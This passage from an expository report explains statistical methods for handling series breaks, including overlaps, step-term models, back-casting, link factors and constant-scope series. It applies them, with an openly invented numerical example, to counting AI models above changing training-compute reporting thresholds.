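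Training runs have no equivalent of Italy's invoice data. Istat's method works because the amount on an invoice is close to the value of the goods imported. An invoice from a cloud company shows how much computing a developer bought, but the developer may have used it for training, experiments or serving customers. A developer with its own chips may have no such invoice.

Estimates of a developer's total computing capacity do not solve this problem. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's 2025 fleet had enough capacity for more than 200 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, but OpenAI may not have completed any.

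Kumar and Manning's forecast resembles Istat's calculation in that it multiplies total compute by the share that goes to training. But Istat takes its shares from other countries' records of actual shipments, whereas Kumar and Manning had to assume that training takes 30% to 40%. Using 40% instead of 30% would increase estimated training compute by a third, while Istat's largest error was less than half a percent.

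Until such records exist, the regulator has to get the information from developers. The shorter HMDA reports are the most useful precedent for setting a lower threshold for basic data than for safety duties. If the safety threshold later rose, newly exempted developers would file a short report instead, and their models would stay in the statistics.

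## Running old and new rules side by side

A short report for newly exempted developers can be useful even if it is required for only a year or two, because it creates an overlap period in which the regulator collects data under both the old and the new rules. Statistical agencies use the same method when they redesign a survey. They run both designs on the same population at the same time, so a real change in the population cannot explain a systematic difference between the results. They use that difference to estimate the discontinuity, then adjust one part of the series to the level of the other.

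*Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017) explains that an agency changing only how it processes its records can process the same records both ways, without a second survey. It needs a second set of data if the change affects the records themselves, as a new questionnaire does.

### Estimating the discontinuity

For each month with both surveys, the estimated discontinuity is:

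d = new figure − old figure

Both figures come from samples, so both contain chance errors. The standard error is the typical size of such an error, and its square is the variance. If the two samples are independent, their variances add up, and averaging over n months with unrelated errors divides the total by n:

variance of average d = (V_old + V_new) / n

If the new sample is a fraction k of the size of the old one, its variance, V_new, is about V_old / k. If the new survey has a fifth of the regular sample, the estimate of d therefore has three times the variance it would have with a full-size survey, and the agency needs three times as many months to reach the same precision.

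Statistics Netherlands ran its old and new labor force surveys side by side from January to June 2010. Interviewers for the old survey visited households for the first interview, while those for the new one phoned households with a listed number. According to *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities*, 19,150 households responded to the old survey and 16,906 to the new one. The new survey's unemployment figure was on average 55,000 higher, or about 13%, with a standard error of 17,000. The monthly difference ranged from 1,000 to 110,000, with a standard error of about 41,000 for each month.

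A difference is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, and only June's difference met that test. A true jump of 55,000 has about a 27% chance of passing with a one-month overlap and about a 90% chance with a six-month overlap. An agency that treats "not significant" as "no break" after a single month would therefore usually publish a jump of this size as a real rise in unemployment.

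A short overlap can also suggest a jump that doesn't exist. Among men aged 45 to 64, the new design's unemployment estimate was 52,000 higher than the old one's in January and 41,000 lower in February. Both differences were significant, but the average difference over six months was 6,000, with a standard error of 8,000.

In *Using state space models as a statistical impact measurement of survey redesigns*, Zhang, van den Brakel and Tam (2019) calculated how long an overlap Australia would need between the old and new versions of its labor force survey in a hypothetical redesign. They wanted an even chance of detecting a jump of one standard error in the published unemployment figure, or 19,500 people (2.6%).

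| Old survey's sample, compared with normal | New survey's sample | Overlap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 32 months |
| 75% | 75% | 36 months |
| 100% | 50% | More than 44 months |

None of these options fits within the two years they considered feasible. The last two cost about the same. The equal split is more efficient, but it makes the published figures 15% less precise during the overlap. These planning figures are rough. Two years earlier, the same three statisticians had estimated that running two full samples for 18 months would give an 80% chance of detecting a jump of about this size.

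### Overlaps in practice

Statistics Netherlands ran another six-month overlap when it added online questionnaires in 2012, and found a difference of only about 2,000 unemployed people. For a third redesign in 2021, it planned a three-month overlap but extended it to nine months because the pandemic could have caused a real turning point just as the survey changed (van den Brakel, 2022, *Monthly Labour Force Figures during the 2021 Redesign*).

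The new design raised the unemployment estimate by 108,000 on average, with a standard error of 15,000. The first three months alone would have given an increase of 92,000, with a standard error of about 22,000. The longer overlap made the estimate more precise but did not change the conclusion that the break was large. It also kept the old survey running during the lockdown, although the agency had to correct for the loss of in-person interviews in the first half of 2021.

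Italy needed a longer overlap because its new survey had a different seasonal pattern, and an overlap shorter than a year would have left some seasons without a comparison. In 2004 Istat replaced its quarterly labor force survey with one that collects data continuously. It ran both surveys on separate samples for five quarters, from the start of 2003 to the first quarter of 2004 (Discenza, Gallo and colleagues, 2013, *Breaks in the LFS and their treatment*).

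Istat split both series into a trend and a seasonal part and used the five pairs of figures to model how each part of the new series related to the old one. It then recomputed its figures for the 45 quarters from late 1992 to the end of 2003. Users received the recomputed series with the first results of the new survey, so they could compare the two immediately. Because only the first quarter appears twice in the overlap, the recomputed seasonal pattern depends heavily on whether 2003 was a typical year.

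An overlap can also mislead if the two surveys differ in more than their design. From July 1992 to December 1993, the US government tested a new version of its monthly labor survey on 12,000 households, while the regular sample of 60,000 continued with the old version. The test results suggested that the redesign would raise the unemployment rate by half a percentage point. *The CPS After the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1994) reports that the two samples swapped methods in January 1994. If the new method had caused the higher rate, the smaller sample should then have had the lower rate, but its rate remained higher. This suggests that something about the smaller survey had raised the rate, such as its sample, its supervisors or people's awareness that they were part of a test.

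Overlaps also require a lot of resources. The UK's Office for National Statistics is running its old and new labor force surveys together and plans to switch in November 2027 if the evidence supports it. In *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, McKeown and Lambert (2026), two of the office's directors, acknowledge that running both surveys affects the quality of each. The old survey was short of telephone interviewers for part of 2026 and completed fewer interviews than expected.

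Australia's statistics agency avoided a full second survey when its interviewers began using computers. It randomly assigned 10% of them to the new method in October 2003, then raised the share to 40% in February 2004, 70% in June and 100% in August. This let the agency compare the two groups and gave it time to react to problems. But it assigned interviewers instead of individual homes, which made the comparison less precise because each interviewer's habits affect many answers.

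### Estimating the jump without an overlap

If an agency cannot afford an overlap, it can estimate the discontinuity from the series itself, using a model with a step term:

y_t = L_t + S_t + b × x_t + e_t

Here y_t is the figure for period t, L_t is the trend, S_t is the regular seasonal pattern and e_t is chance variation. The step variable x_t is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, so b is the estimated discontinuity. In effect, the model continues the old pattern past the change and measures how far the new figures depart from it. According to van den Brakel and colleagues, Harvey and Durbin proposed this approach in 1986 to measure how Britain's seat-belt law affected road casualties.

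Statistics Netherlands first used a step term after it redesigned its crime survey in 2005. It had no budget to run the old survey alongside the new one, and the number of reported offences rose sharply just as the government was trying to reduce crime. The step term let the agency separate the effect of the redesign from the trend in crime. For the next redesign, in 2008, it paid for a small overlap, with 6,500 respondents under the new design and 19,000 under the old one, because it considered a model alone too risky for such an important survey.

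The model assumes that nothing real happened at the same moment to move the series away from its previous pattern. If a recession begins in the month of the redesign, the rise in unemployment becomes part of b, and the adjusted series hides the recession. Analysts cannot detect this error from the series alone, because a recession and a survey effect of the same size would produce the same figures.

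The estimate also takes time to stabilize, about 12 months in simulations of the Australian survey. With only one figure after the change, b equals the gap between that figure and the projected pattern. Van den Brakel, Smith and Compton (2008), in *Quality procedures for survey transitions*, call the method a second-best option and the delay its main drawback.

### Combining an overlap with a step term

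An agency can also run a small overlap and use the result as a starting estimate for b, which the model then updates as new figures arrive. In the simplest case, with two independent estimates b1 and b2 that have variances v1 and v2, the combined estimate is:

b = (b1/v1 + b2/v2) / (1/v1 + 1/v2)

Suppose an overlap gives an estimated jump of 50,000 with a standard error of 20,000, and the step model gives 80,000 with a standard error of 40,000. The overlap estimate gets four times the weight of the step model's, so the combined estimate is 56,000, with a standard error of about 18,000.

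In the Australian simulations, a full-size overlap of 12 months followed by 19 months of new data reached the target precision for unemployment. This takes about as long as the 32-month overlap, but the agency pays to run both surveys for only 12 months. Without an overlap, the step model never reached the target, and the smallest jump it could reliably detect remained about twice as large as Zhang and colleagues wanted.

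The Dutch survey interviews each participant five times, three months apart. In 2010 and 2021, Statistics Netherlands ran the old and new versions side by side only for the first interview and used step terms for the other four. It treated the average jump measured in the overlap as exact, which gave a smoother transition but ignored the uncertainty in that average.

A related series that the redesign does not affect can help the model separate real changes from effects of the redesign. For unemployment, this could be the number of people registered at employment offices. Hungnes, Skjerpen and colleagues (2022), in *Structural break in the Norwegian LFS due to the 2021 redesign*, combined such series with an overlap and a step term.

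### Overlap designs for AI reporting

The formulas for sampling error matter much less for AI reporting, because a regulator collects reports on every model above its threshold instead of a sample. If the reports state training compute, the regulator can apply both thresholds to the same records and count the difference exactly. The main problem is that when a threshold rises, developers below the new one stop reporting.

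#### When a threshold rises

For one or two years after the change, a regulator could require developers to file a short form for every model above the old threshold. The form would need only the developer's name, the model's name, the date training ended, the training compute and the method of estimating it. The table extends the invented example of 100 models a year to a third year, assuming that compute again grows fourfold. The threshold rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP at the start of the second year.

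| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | 15.9 | 34.5 | 57.9 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 2.3 | 8.1 | 21.2 |
| Models between the thresholds | 13.6 | 26.4 | 36.7 |

The first year's reports cover both groups, so that year already serves as an overlap. But without the short form, the regulator's only count for the second year would be the 8.1 models above the new threshold. If it added the first year's gap of 13.6 to that count, it would estimate 21.7 models above the old threshold, but the actual number was 34.5.

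The discontinuity nearly triples in two years, so the assumption labor statisticians often make, that a discontinuity stays the same size, does not hold here. A fixed ratio would not work either, because the share of models above 10^25 that also exceed 10^26 rises from 14% to 37%. A second year of short forms would show how quickly the gap is changing, but once the forms end, any estimate for the missing range will soon be out of date.

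The short form should be compulsory, because developers that volunteer may not be typical. In 2020, the US mortgage lenders that kept reporting when they could have stopped were growing unusually fast. Experience with the American labor survey suggests also checking whether the short form itself changes what developers report. For example, a developer that no longer has safety duties might estimate its compute less carefully. The regulator could compare each short form with the developer's last full report, or ask a few developers for hardware records.

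#### When a threshold falls

A regulator that lowers its threshold can ask companies reporting for the first time to provide data for one earlier year. Suppose it lowers the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in the second year of the example and receives 72.6 reports. The first-year records contain only the 15.9 models above 10^25, but another 34.1 were between the two thresholds. Adding those brings the first-year total to 50, so the count grew by 45% in the second year.

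This method misses developers that have since closed or stopped training large models. If they trained a tenth of the 34.1 models, the first-year total would be 46.6, and growth would appear to be 56%. To reduce this error, the law should require a report from anyone who trained a model above the new threshold in either year, even if they have nothing to report for the current year, though developers that no longer exist would still be missing.

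The regulator should announce the request before the earlier year begins, so that developers keep the necessary records. EU providers of general-purpose models already have to document their computing resources, except for many open-source models. Data requested from several years back would be less reliable, because staff leave and small developers may not have kept their hardware logs.

#### When the counting rule changes

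A regulator that changes what counts as training compute could ask developers to calculate their totals under both the old and new definitions for a year. Italy's statistics agency, Istat, did something similar when it changed its classification of industries. From 2008 to 2010, it used a single interview to record each job under both classifications. Most job descriptions had one clear match in the new system, but about 1,800 of 10,200 needed manual revision.

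For AI, a developer might report two compute totals, one that includes private synthetic data and one that leaves it out. The data would have to cover every model above the threshold by either total. If the regulator asked for both totals only when the new one exceeded the threshold, it would miss models that exceeded it only by the old total.

#### Cost and legal authority

A short form would cost far less than a second labor survey. A developer close to the threshold has to estimate its compute anyway to know whether it exceeds the threshold. In the example, the regulator would receive only about 26 short forms in the first year after the change. Developers may still object, since regulators usually raise a threshold to reduce developers' paperwork.

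Legal authority is a bigger obstacle. In the EU, a short form would probably require an amendment to the AI Act. The Commission could instead announce the new threshold a year before it applies. This would provide another year of complete data without a new form, but smaller developers would also keep their full safety duties for that year.

If California's legislature raises the threshold, it could add a temporary short form in the same law. New York's legislature would have to do the same, because the supervising office's power over disclosure statements would not extend to developers no longer covered by the law under a higher threshold.

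#### Small numbers

Only about a dozen developers are known to have trained models above 10^25 FLOP, so a single one that fails to file could noticeably change the result, whereas one missing answer hardly matters in a survey of 19,000 households. Even if every developer reports, the number of models trained in a given year varies by chance. If the number between the two thresholds varies like a count of independent events, its standard deviation in the second year of the example is about 5, or a fifth of the 26.4 models. One year may therefore be unusual, which is another reason to keep the form for two years.

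Publishing both counts can also reveal confidential information. If a regulator reports nine models above the old threshold and eight above the new one, competitors know that one model falls between them and may be able to guess which. The regulator could instead publish a two-year total or give researchers secure access to the records.

### Would a step term work for AI?

Almost any change to AI reporting rules is likely to coincide with a real change in what the data measure. Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 FLOP grew by an average of five a quarter in 2024, so a regulator would have trouble finding a quarter without an important release.

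The release of Grok-3 in February 2025 shows how a step term could mislead. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok-3 used about nine times as much training compute as the largest earlier model. Suppose a regulator had raised its threshold slightly the month before, when reported models averaged 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and then received reports on Grok-3 and two models of that average size. The geometric mean would have more than doubled. With a step term, the whole increase would have been counted as an effect of the new threshold, even if that threshold had excluded no models.

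Counts have the same problem. In the invented example, if several earlier years of data let an analyst correctly project 34.5 models above 10^25 FLOP for the second year, and the regulator receives 8.1 reports after the threshold rises to 10^26, the step term is a drop of 26.4, which is the rule's actual effect. If a new generation of models arrives that year and raises typical compute tenfold instead of fourfold, there would be 50 models above the old threshold and 15.9 above the new one. The rule change would then remove 34.1 models from the count, but the step term would show a drop of only 18.6. An analyst who used it to adjust the series would estimate 34.5 models above the old threshold instead of 50 and miss the new generation's effect entirely.

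The timing of a rule change may also be linked to the timing of model releases. Developers might release models early to avoid a new duty or wait until a higher threshold exempts them. Regulators are also most likely to raise a threshold when many models are about to cross it. Statistics Netherlands could keep its old survey running until the worst of the lockdown had passed, but AI development is unlikely to have a similarly quiet period.

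The EU has also collected notifications only since August 2025, which is too short a period to estimate a trend, a seasonal pattern and a step. Epoch AI's database goes back much further and could serve as the related series in a combined model, because its inclusion rules do not depend on the legal threshold. For example, it would have included Grok-3 under any reporting law. But the model would work only if the relationship between the database and the official reports were stable, and that relationship would change if developers disclosed less to the public.

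A step term would be more useful for a monthly count of models above 10^23 FLOP, because there are hundreds of them and a single release matters little. No authority collects such a count. For the few models near the frontier, even one year of short forms would be better evidence than a step term.

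## Back-casting, linking and constant-scope series

After changing a threshold, a regulator can recompute earlier years as if the new rule had always applied. Statisticians call this back-casting. *Backcasting*, from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, describes it as forecasting backwards in time. Most of the guidance concerns changes to industry classifications, which move firms between categories much as a new threshold moves models in or out of a count.

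### Three ways to recompute the past

When EU countries adopted a new industry classification in 2009, 196 of the old classes carried over with exactly the same firms. In 214 other cases, firms from several old classes moved into several new ones. *Sampling and estimation techniques for the implementation of new classification systems* (van den Brakel, 2010) reports these counts and describes three ways to rebuild the earlier figures.

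The micro approach is the most accurate, but it takes a lot of work. The agency goes back to the individual records, gives each firm its new code and adds up the figures again. Britain's business register listed about 2.7 million sites, and only 1.7 million had a description good enough for recoding. The Office for National Statistics assigned codes to most of the others at random, in the proportions it had found among the recoded sites (Smith and James, *Changing industrial classification to SIC(2007) at the UK Office for National Statistics*).

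Public data list 33 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, few enough for an official to check each record by hand. Random assignment would be a mistake with so few cases, because misclassifying one model would change the count by 3%.

The macro approach uses only totals. For one year in which every firm has both codes, the agency calculates what share of each old category belongs in each new one. It then applies these conversion factors to the totals of earlier years:

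new total = sum of (share of each old category that moves × total of that old category)

If a new category takes 30% of an old one with €200 million in sales and all of another with €50 million, its back-cast total is 0.3 × 200 + 50, or €110 million.

Britain's statisticians applied the 2008 shares to every earlier year, in many series back to the 1990s, because they lacked the resources to recode older registers. That is reasonable for industries that change slowly, but van den Brakel warns that fixed shares easily produce an unrealistic history for new activities. If reasoning models made up 60% of all language models in the year with double codes, applying that share to 2022 would classify 60% of that year's language models as reasoning models, although none existed yet.

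The remaining approach combines the other two. The agency recodes individual records for a few benchmark years and estimates the shares in between by assuming they change gradually. If a share is 10% in one benchmark year and 40% six years later, a straight line between them gives 25% after three years. Experts can adjust the line if they know when a new activity began.

Agencies often use different methods for different periods. Statistics Denmark reworked individual records from 2005 onward and converted totals for earlier years. Switching methods can create a new jump in the series, so the British statistics office also made converted estimates for 2009, when it already had recoded data, and used the difference between the two to remove the jump.

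These methods depend on having at least one year of data coded under both the old and new classifications, which Eurostat's *Implementation of an economic activity classification in Business Registers and Backcasting* (2025) calls an "essential precondition". For the latest revision, European Commission rules call for business statistics under both versions for 2025, and monthly and quarterly statistics under both for 2026 and 2027.

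### Raising and lowering a threshold

The micro approach is simple when a threshold rises. In the invented example of 100 models a year, the regulator can pick out the 2.3 models above 10^26 FLOP from the first year's 15.9 reports on models above 10^25 FLOP. This requires no conversion factor or assumption about how training compute is distributed.

A count can be recomputed only if the records state each model's compute and the rule for counting compute has stayed the same. Any errors in the reports will remain in the recomputed count.

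When a threshold falls, the regulator has no earlier records for the newly covered developers, because they did not have to report before. It has to estimate the missing figures. Smith and James describe an extreme case, which they call structural zeroes, where the old statistics left out a whole activity, so there is no old figure to multiply by a conversion factor. For example, Britain's new classification added motor fuel to retail sales, and the statisticians had to take the earlier fuel sales from a different survey.

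By Epoch AI's estimates, a US register with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have contained no models for 2024, a year in which about 20 models passed 10^25 FLOP. If the government had later lowered the threshold to 10^25, it could not have corrected the 2024 count by multiplying it by a linking factor, because the result would still have been zero.

This asymmetry strengthens the case for a separate, lower threshold for data collection.

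### Splicing techniques from climate reporting

Governments have a similar problem with their greenhouse gas inventories, which must be comparable across many years. *Time Series Consistency* (Witi, Romano et al., 2019), a chapter of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidelines, asks countries to calculate a full time series whenever they add a source of emissions. This includes sources that were once too small to be worth covering and then grew quickly. Such growth is also the usual reason to lower a compute threshold. If a country cannot estimate the whole series, it should document why.

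Splicing means joining different methods or data into one series. UN-REDD (2021), a United Nations forest program, lists four splicing techniques from the IPCC guidelines. The table applies them to a case in which a regulator lowers its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP at the start of the second year and wants to know how many models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in the first year. The true number is 15.9.

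| Technique | What the analyst does | When it is valid | Estimate for year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Scales the old series by its ratio to the new one in a period that has both | The ratio was the same in earlier years | 9.7 |
| Surrogate data | Assumes the missing figures moved in proportion to a related series | The two series really do move in proportion | 15.9 if the related series has steady coverage |
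| Interpolation | Draws a line across a gap | Data exist on both sides and the change between them was steady | None, because there are no data before the gap |
| Extrapolation | Continues the new series' trend backward | The earlier trend was the same | 20.5 |

The extrapolated figure cannot be calculated until the third year, when the count above 10^25 FLOP rises from 34.5 to 57.9, or 1.68-fold. Dividing 34.5 by 1.68 gives an estimate of 20.5 for the first year. This is too high because the count grew faster between the first and second years, by a factor of 2.2.

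Interpolation suits data that an agency collects at intervals, such as a forest survey every five or ten years. It works badly if something unusual happens between collections. US mortgage lenders reported 15.1 million applications in 2019 and 10 million in 2023, under the same reporting threshold. A straight line between those years gives 13.8 million for 2020, but lenders reported 22.7 million because so many homeowners refinanced.

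Witi and colleagues consider the overlap technique most suitable when a measuring instrument changes, such as when a new satellite is introduced, because the new instrument can't measure earlier years. The technique is less suited to a new reporting threshold, because the ratio between figures collected under two thresholds is much less stable than the ratio between readings from two good instruments.

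### Testing a link factor

The ratio used in the overlap technique is called a link factor. McElroy (2024), in *Reclassification Testing and Rectification for Time Series Survey Discontinuities*, research from the US Census Bureau, estimates it as the geometric mean of the ratios in the overlap period:

link factor = (r1 × r2 × … × rK)^(1/K)

Each r is the new-rule figure divided by the old-rule figure for one period, and K is the number of periods. The method assumes the same factor held in all earlier periods.

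In the second year of the invented example, 34.5 models are above 10^25 FLOP and 8.1 are above 10^26, so the link factor from the lower threshold to the higher one is 0.234. Multiplying the first year's 15.9 models above 10^25 by this factor gives an estimate of 3.7 above 10^26, but the true number is 2.3. Dividing the first year's 2.3 models above 10^26 by the factor gives an estimate of 9.7 above 10^25 (from unrounded figures), but the true number is 15.9.

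The errors also distort growth. The back-cast count of models above 10^26 FLOP rises 2.2-fold, from 3.7 to 8.1, while the true count rises 3.5-fold. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP also grew 2.2-fold, because a constant link factor always gives the back-cast series the growth rate of the series it came from.

The factor fails because the whole distribution is moving, so the count above the higher threshold grows faster. The true factor rises from 0.143 in the first year to 0.234 in the second and 0.366 in the third.

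A constant factor would be correct if model sizes followed a power law with a fixed slope. Growth would then multiply the counts above both thresholds by the same amount, so their ratio would stay the same. The available evidence suggests that the ratio for AI models is changing. In Epoch AI's data, none of the 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 exceeded 10^26, but two of 33 did by mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that this share will rise from 16% at the end of 2025 to 49% at the end of 2028. These are running totals, so the share among each year's new models would change faster.

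#### Using a longer overlap

A second year of overlap data can make the estimate worse if the analyst averages the two years' factors. The geometric mean of the factors for the second and third years is 0.293, which gives an estimate of 4.6 models above 10^26 FLOP in the first year, twice the true number.

The second year helps check whether the factor is stable. Applying the second year's factor to the third year gives 13.6 models above 10^26 FLOP, but developers reported 21.2, so a constant factor is clearly wrong. Van den Brakel suggests extending the period of double coding for this check and letting the factors follow a trend if necessary.

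In the example, the factor grows 1.56-fold from the second year to the third. Assuming the same growth a year earlier gives a first-year factor of 0.150, close to the true 0.143. With this factor, the estimate of models above 10^26 FLOP improves to 2.4, and the reverse estimate, of models above 10^25, improves to 15.1. Interpolation works about as well. If the analyst knows the factors for the first and third years, using their geometric mean for the second gives an estimate of 7.9 models above 10^26, compared with the true 8.1.

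These results are good partly because compute in the example grows by the same factor every year. A real trend would be less regular, and errors would accumulate the further back the analyst went. The UN Statistics Division's draft *Handbook on Backcasting* (2018) warns that "mechanical" methods can exaggerate or flatten past economic cycles when there are no new data for the period. A trending link factor could likewise smooth away a year in which few large models came out.

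McElroy's formal test of whether a restated series fits the new one extends one series with a statistical model and checks whether the other deviates from that extension by more than chance would explain. To illustrate it, McElroy took 31 years of sales by car-parts stores and added two invented figures, 50% and 70% above the last real one. The test statistic was 200, and anything above 6 counts as a mismatch. The best adjustment that preserved the growth rate reduced it to 9.7, still above the threshold. The EU's notifications are too recent for this kind of test.

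#### Counts and totals need different factors

Smith and James report that Britain's statisticians used separate conversion factors for sales and employment. A single set would have fit one of the two badly, but separate sets made measures that combine them, such as productivity, less consistent.

The number of models and their total compute likewise need different link factors. In the second year of the example, models above 10^26 FLOP make up 23% of those above 10^25 but would be expected to account for 84% of their compute, up from 68% a year earlier. Using the second year's factors would overstate the first year's total compute above 10^26 by 23% and the number of models by 64%. In practice, one very large training run could change the compute factor substantially in a single year, so the smaller error for compute is less certain than these figures suggest.

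Grouping similar models would also help. *Producing historical time series for STS-statistics in NACE Rev.2* (2009), from Statistics Netherlands, concludes that simple methods give reasonable approximations, but that the quality is lower for categories that mix different kinds of firms. The group of all models above 10^25 FLOP is similarly mixed, since some barely exceed the threshold and others exceed it fiftyfold.

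### Constant-scope series

An analyst can avoid estimation by publishing only figures that the same rule covers every year. Several such rules are possible, and they suit different questions.

A fixed compute line shows how many models exceed a certain size, which is useful to a legislature that thinks certain dangers begin at that size. The line must be at least as high as the highest threshold ever in force, so every increase removes more data. If the regulator in the example later raised its threshold to 10^27 FLOP, a comparable series would average 0.1 models in the first year, 0.8 in the second and 3.6 in the third. Readers could learn almost nothing about AI development from the early figures.

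Chaining growth rates across a change of threshold keeps more data but can give a figure that matches the growth above neither threshold. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew 2.2-fold from the first year to the second, and the number above 10^26 grew 2.6-fold from the second to the third. Multiplying these rates gives 5.7-fold growth over two years, but over that period the number above 10^25 grew 3.7-fold and the number above 10^26 grew 9.3-fold.

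A fixed panel follows the same developers over time, so it shows whether companies that were already large are training more models or larger ones. New reporting duties for other companies do not affect it, which makes it useful when a revenue threshold changes or another state passes a law. However, it leaves out newcomers. If the developers of 16 models above 10^25 FLOP in the first year train 20 in the second, while new companies train 14, the panel shows growth of 25% even though the total has more than doubled.

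Panels also lose members. A developer whose revenue falls below $500 million may stop filing quarterly summaries in California, and an analyst who drops it from both years is left with the more successful firms. Mergers are easier to handle, because the analyst can treat the merged companies as one in all earlier years. To limit both kinds of bias, a regulator could choose a new panel every year and compare each panel only with the year before, although this would still miss each newcomer's first year.

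A fixed-rank series, such as the ten largest training runs of each year, shows how fast the frontier is moving. The analyst has to publish the size of the runs, since their number is always ten, and all ten must be above the reporting threshold in every year. If one company trained six of the ten largest models, the average size would mostly reflect that company's plans. Ranking developers by their largest run would better show whether several companies are at the frontier.

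For the EU, the most useful pair of series would probably be the number of training runs above a fixed compute level and the average size of the five largest runs. If the reporting threshold rose, the first series would lose some detail, but the second would most likely continue unchanged.

### An independent database as surrogate data

If an authority lowers its threshold, a database such as Epoch AI's could help fill in the earlier years. The calculation is:

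estimated official count in year 1 = official count in year 2 × (database count in year 1 / database count in year 2)

The database doesn't have to be complete, as long as it covers the same share of models in both years. Suppose it contains 60% of all models above 10^25 FLOP in each year of the example, which is 9.54 in the first and 20.7 in the second. The estimate for the first year is 34.5 × 9.54 / 20.7, or 15.9, which is correct because the 60% cancels out in the ratio.

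A change in the database's coverage between years biases the estimate. If the database contained 80% of the models in the first year and 60% in the second, the estimate would be 21.2, a third too high, and growth would appear to be 1.6-fold instead of 2.2-fold. Such a fall in coverage is plausible, because the leading developers now publish less about their training than they used to.

The regulator could check coverage by looking up each reported model in the database. If it found 16 of 20 one year and 18 of 30 the next, coverage would have fallen from 80% to 60%, and the regulator could correct for the decline. But for the years before the change, it could check only models above the old, higher threshold. It would have to assume that coverage of smaller models changed in the same way, although smaller models are the most likely to escape public notice.

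Random errors in the database's compute estimates also raise the count. Far more models are just below a high threshold than just above it, so more are wrongly counted than wrongly left out. If every estimate had errors as large as those from Epoch AI's benchmark method, the first-year count above 10^25 FLOP in the example would be about 18 instead of 15.9, and the count above 10^26 would be more than 3 instead of 2.3.

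The official data could also contaminate the database. Once the European Commission publishes its list of models with systemic risk, Epoch AI's staff will probably add any they had missed, which would suddenly improve coverage. An analyst should therefore use a copy of the database from before the list came out, or use each entry's publication date to leave out the additions.

Eurostat's *Back-casting and back-cast data availability* (2005) discusses filling gaps in national data with Eurostat's own estimates. Eurostat called the likely basis for these estimates "extremely fragile" and wanted to use them only as a last resort, after asking national statistical offices for the data they had. The same order makes sense for AI, because a developer's own records from the year before are better evidence than an outside estimate. The database is most useful for years so far back that developers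 no longer have records.

### Confidentiality with few reporting companies

Back-casting makes it harder to protect company secrets because it adds a second published version of the same series. Eurostat's guidance on back-casting covers this risk.

Suppose a regulator publishes total training compute of 1.23 × 10^27 FLOP for models above 10^25, and later adds a recomputed total of 1.20 × 10^27 for those above 10^26. If only one model falls between the thresholds, anyone can subtract one total from the other and learn that its developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither total reveals this alone, so the regulator has to check each new figure against everything it has already published.

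Statistical agencies commonly withhold a total if fewer than three firms contribute to it. Even with three, the total may not conceal each firm's figure if one firm is much larger than the others. If three developers use 5 × 10^26, 4 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the total is 5.6 × 10^26. The second developer can subtract its own compute and learn that the largest used at most 5.2 × 10^26, which is within 4% of the true figure. New York and Illinois will name every registered developer, which makes such estimates easier because each developer will know whose compute is in the total.

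Rounding is a common way to reduce the risk of disclosure, and Britain's statisticians used it where appropriate on the conversion factors they published. But rounding distorts small numbers more than large ones. If a regulator rounds counts to the nearest five, three models in one year and seven in the next are both reported as five, which hides growth of 133%.

A regulator could publish the number of models every year and hold back total compute until enough developers contribute to it. Developers could also agree to publication, and a company that has already announced its training compute would lose little by agreeing. If neither is possible, the regulator could publish an index with the first year set to 100. This hides the amounts from the public, but a company that was the only contributor in the first year could calculate every later total from the index.

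### What to publish with a broken series

New Zealand's official data site, data.govt.nz, recommends that an agency making a substantial revision publish consistent figures for earlier years, analyze the differences between the old and new series, and explain how the revision affects the agency's earlier statements. The European Environment Agency's *Time series consistency* requires countries to document any differences in method within an emissions series.

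For a regulator that lowers its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the published table could look like this. The figures are again from the invented example, rounded to whole models:

| Year | Threshold in force | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Models above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 2 | 13, estimated (90% interval: 3 to 39) |
| 2 (series break) | 10^25 | 8 | 34 |
| 3 | 10^25 | 21 | 58 |

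The third column is the constant-scope series and needs no estimation. The last column is the back-cast figure, which is the first year's count of two reported models divided by the trending link factor of 0.150. The analyst should also mark the break in the data file, for example with a letter beside the figure, because many users download the numbers without reading the notes.

The interval is wide because the estimate depends on just two models. It assumes that each model above 10^25 FLOP had the same 15% chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP. If there were 39 models, there would be about a 5% chance that two or fewer exceeded 10^26 FLOP. One more report in the first year would have raised the estimate from 13 to 20. The interval also leaves out error in the link factor, so the regulator should publish the result of at least one other method. For example, using the constant factor of 0.234 would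 give an estimate of 8.5.

The notes should give the counting rule in enough detail for someone else to apply it, including which computation counts toward the total, when a modified model becomes a new one, and whether a model is counted in the year of its notification, the end of its training or its release. They should also record the date and wording of each earlier rule. Such a record would have prevented the confusion over Epoch AI's "frontier" label.

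If the authority does not publish a back-cast series, users will make their own. The UN Statistics Division warns that this leads to competing versions of the same history. It argues that the statistical office is best placed to produce the series because it knows the data and how it compiled them. The case is even stronger for AI, since only the authority has the confidential records.

The handbook also cites an International Monetary Fund standard that calls for at least five years of consistent data. EU notifications began in August 2025, so even if the threshold does not change, the first five full calendar years will not be complete until the end of 2030. If the Commission raises the threshold before then, it can still meet the standard by recomputing the earlier counts from its notifications. It would also need to correct any earlier statement about the trend, such as a report that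 the number of very large models had fallen.
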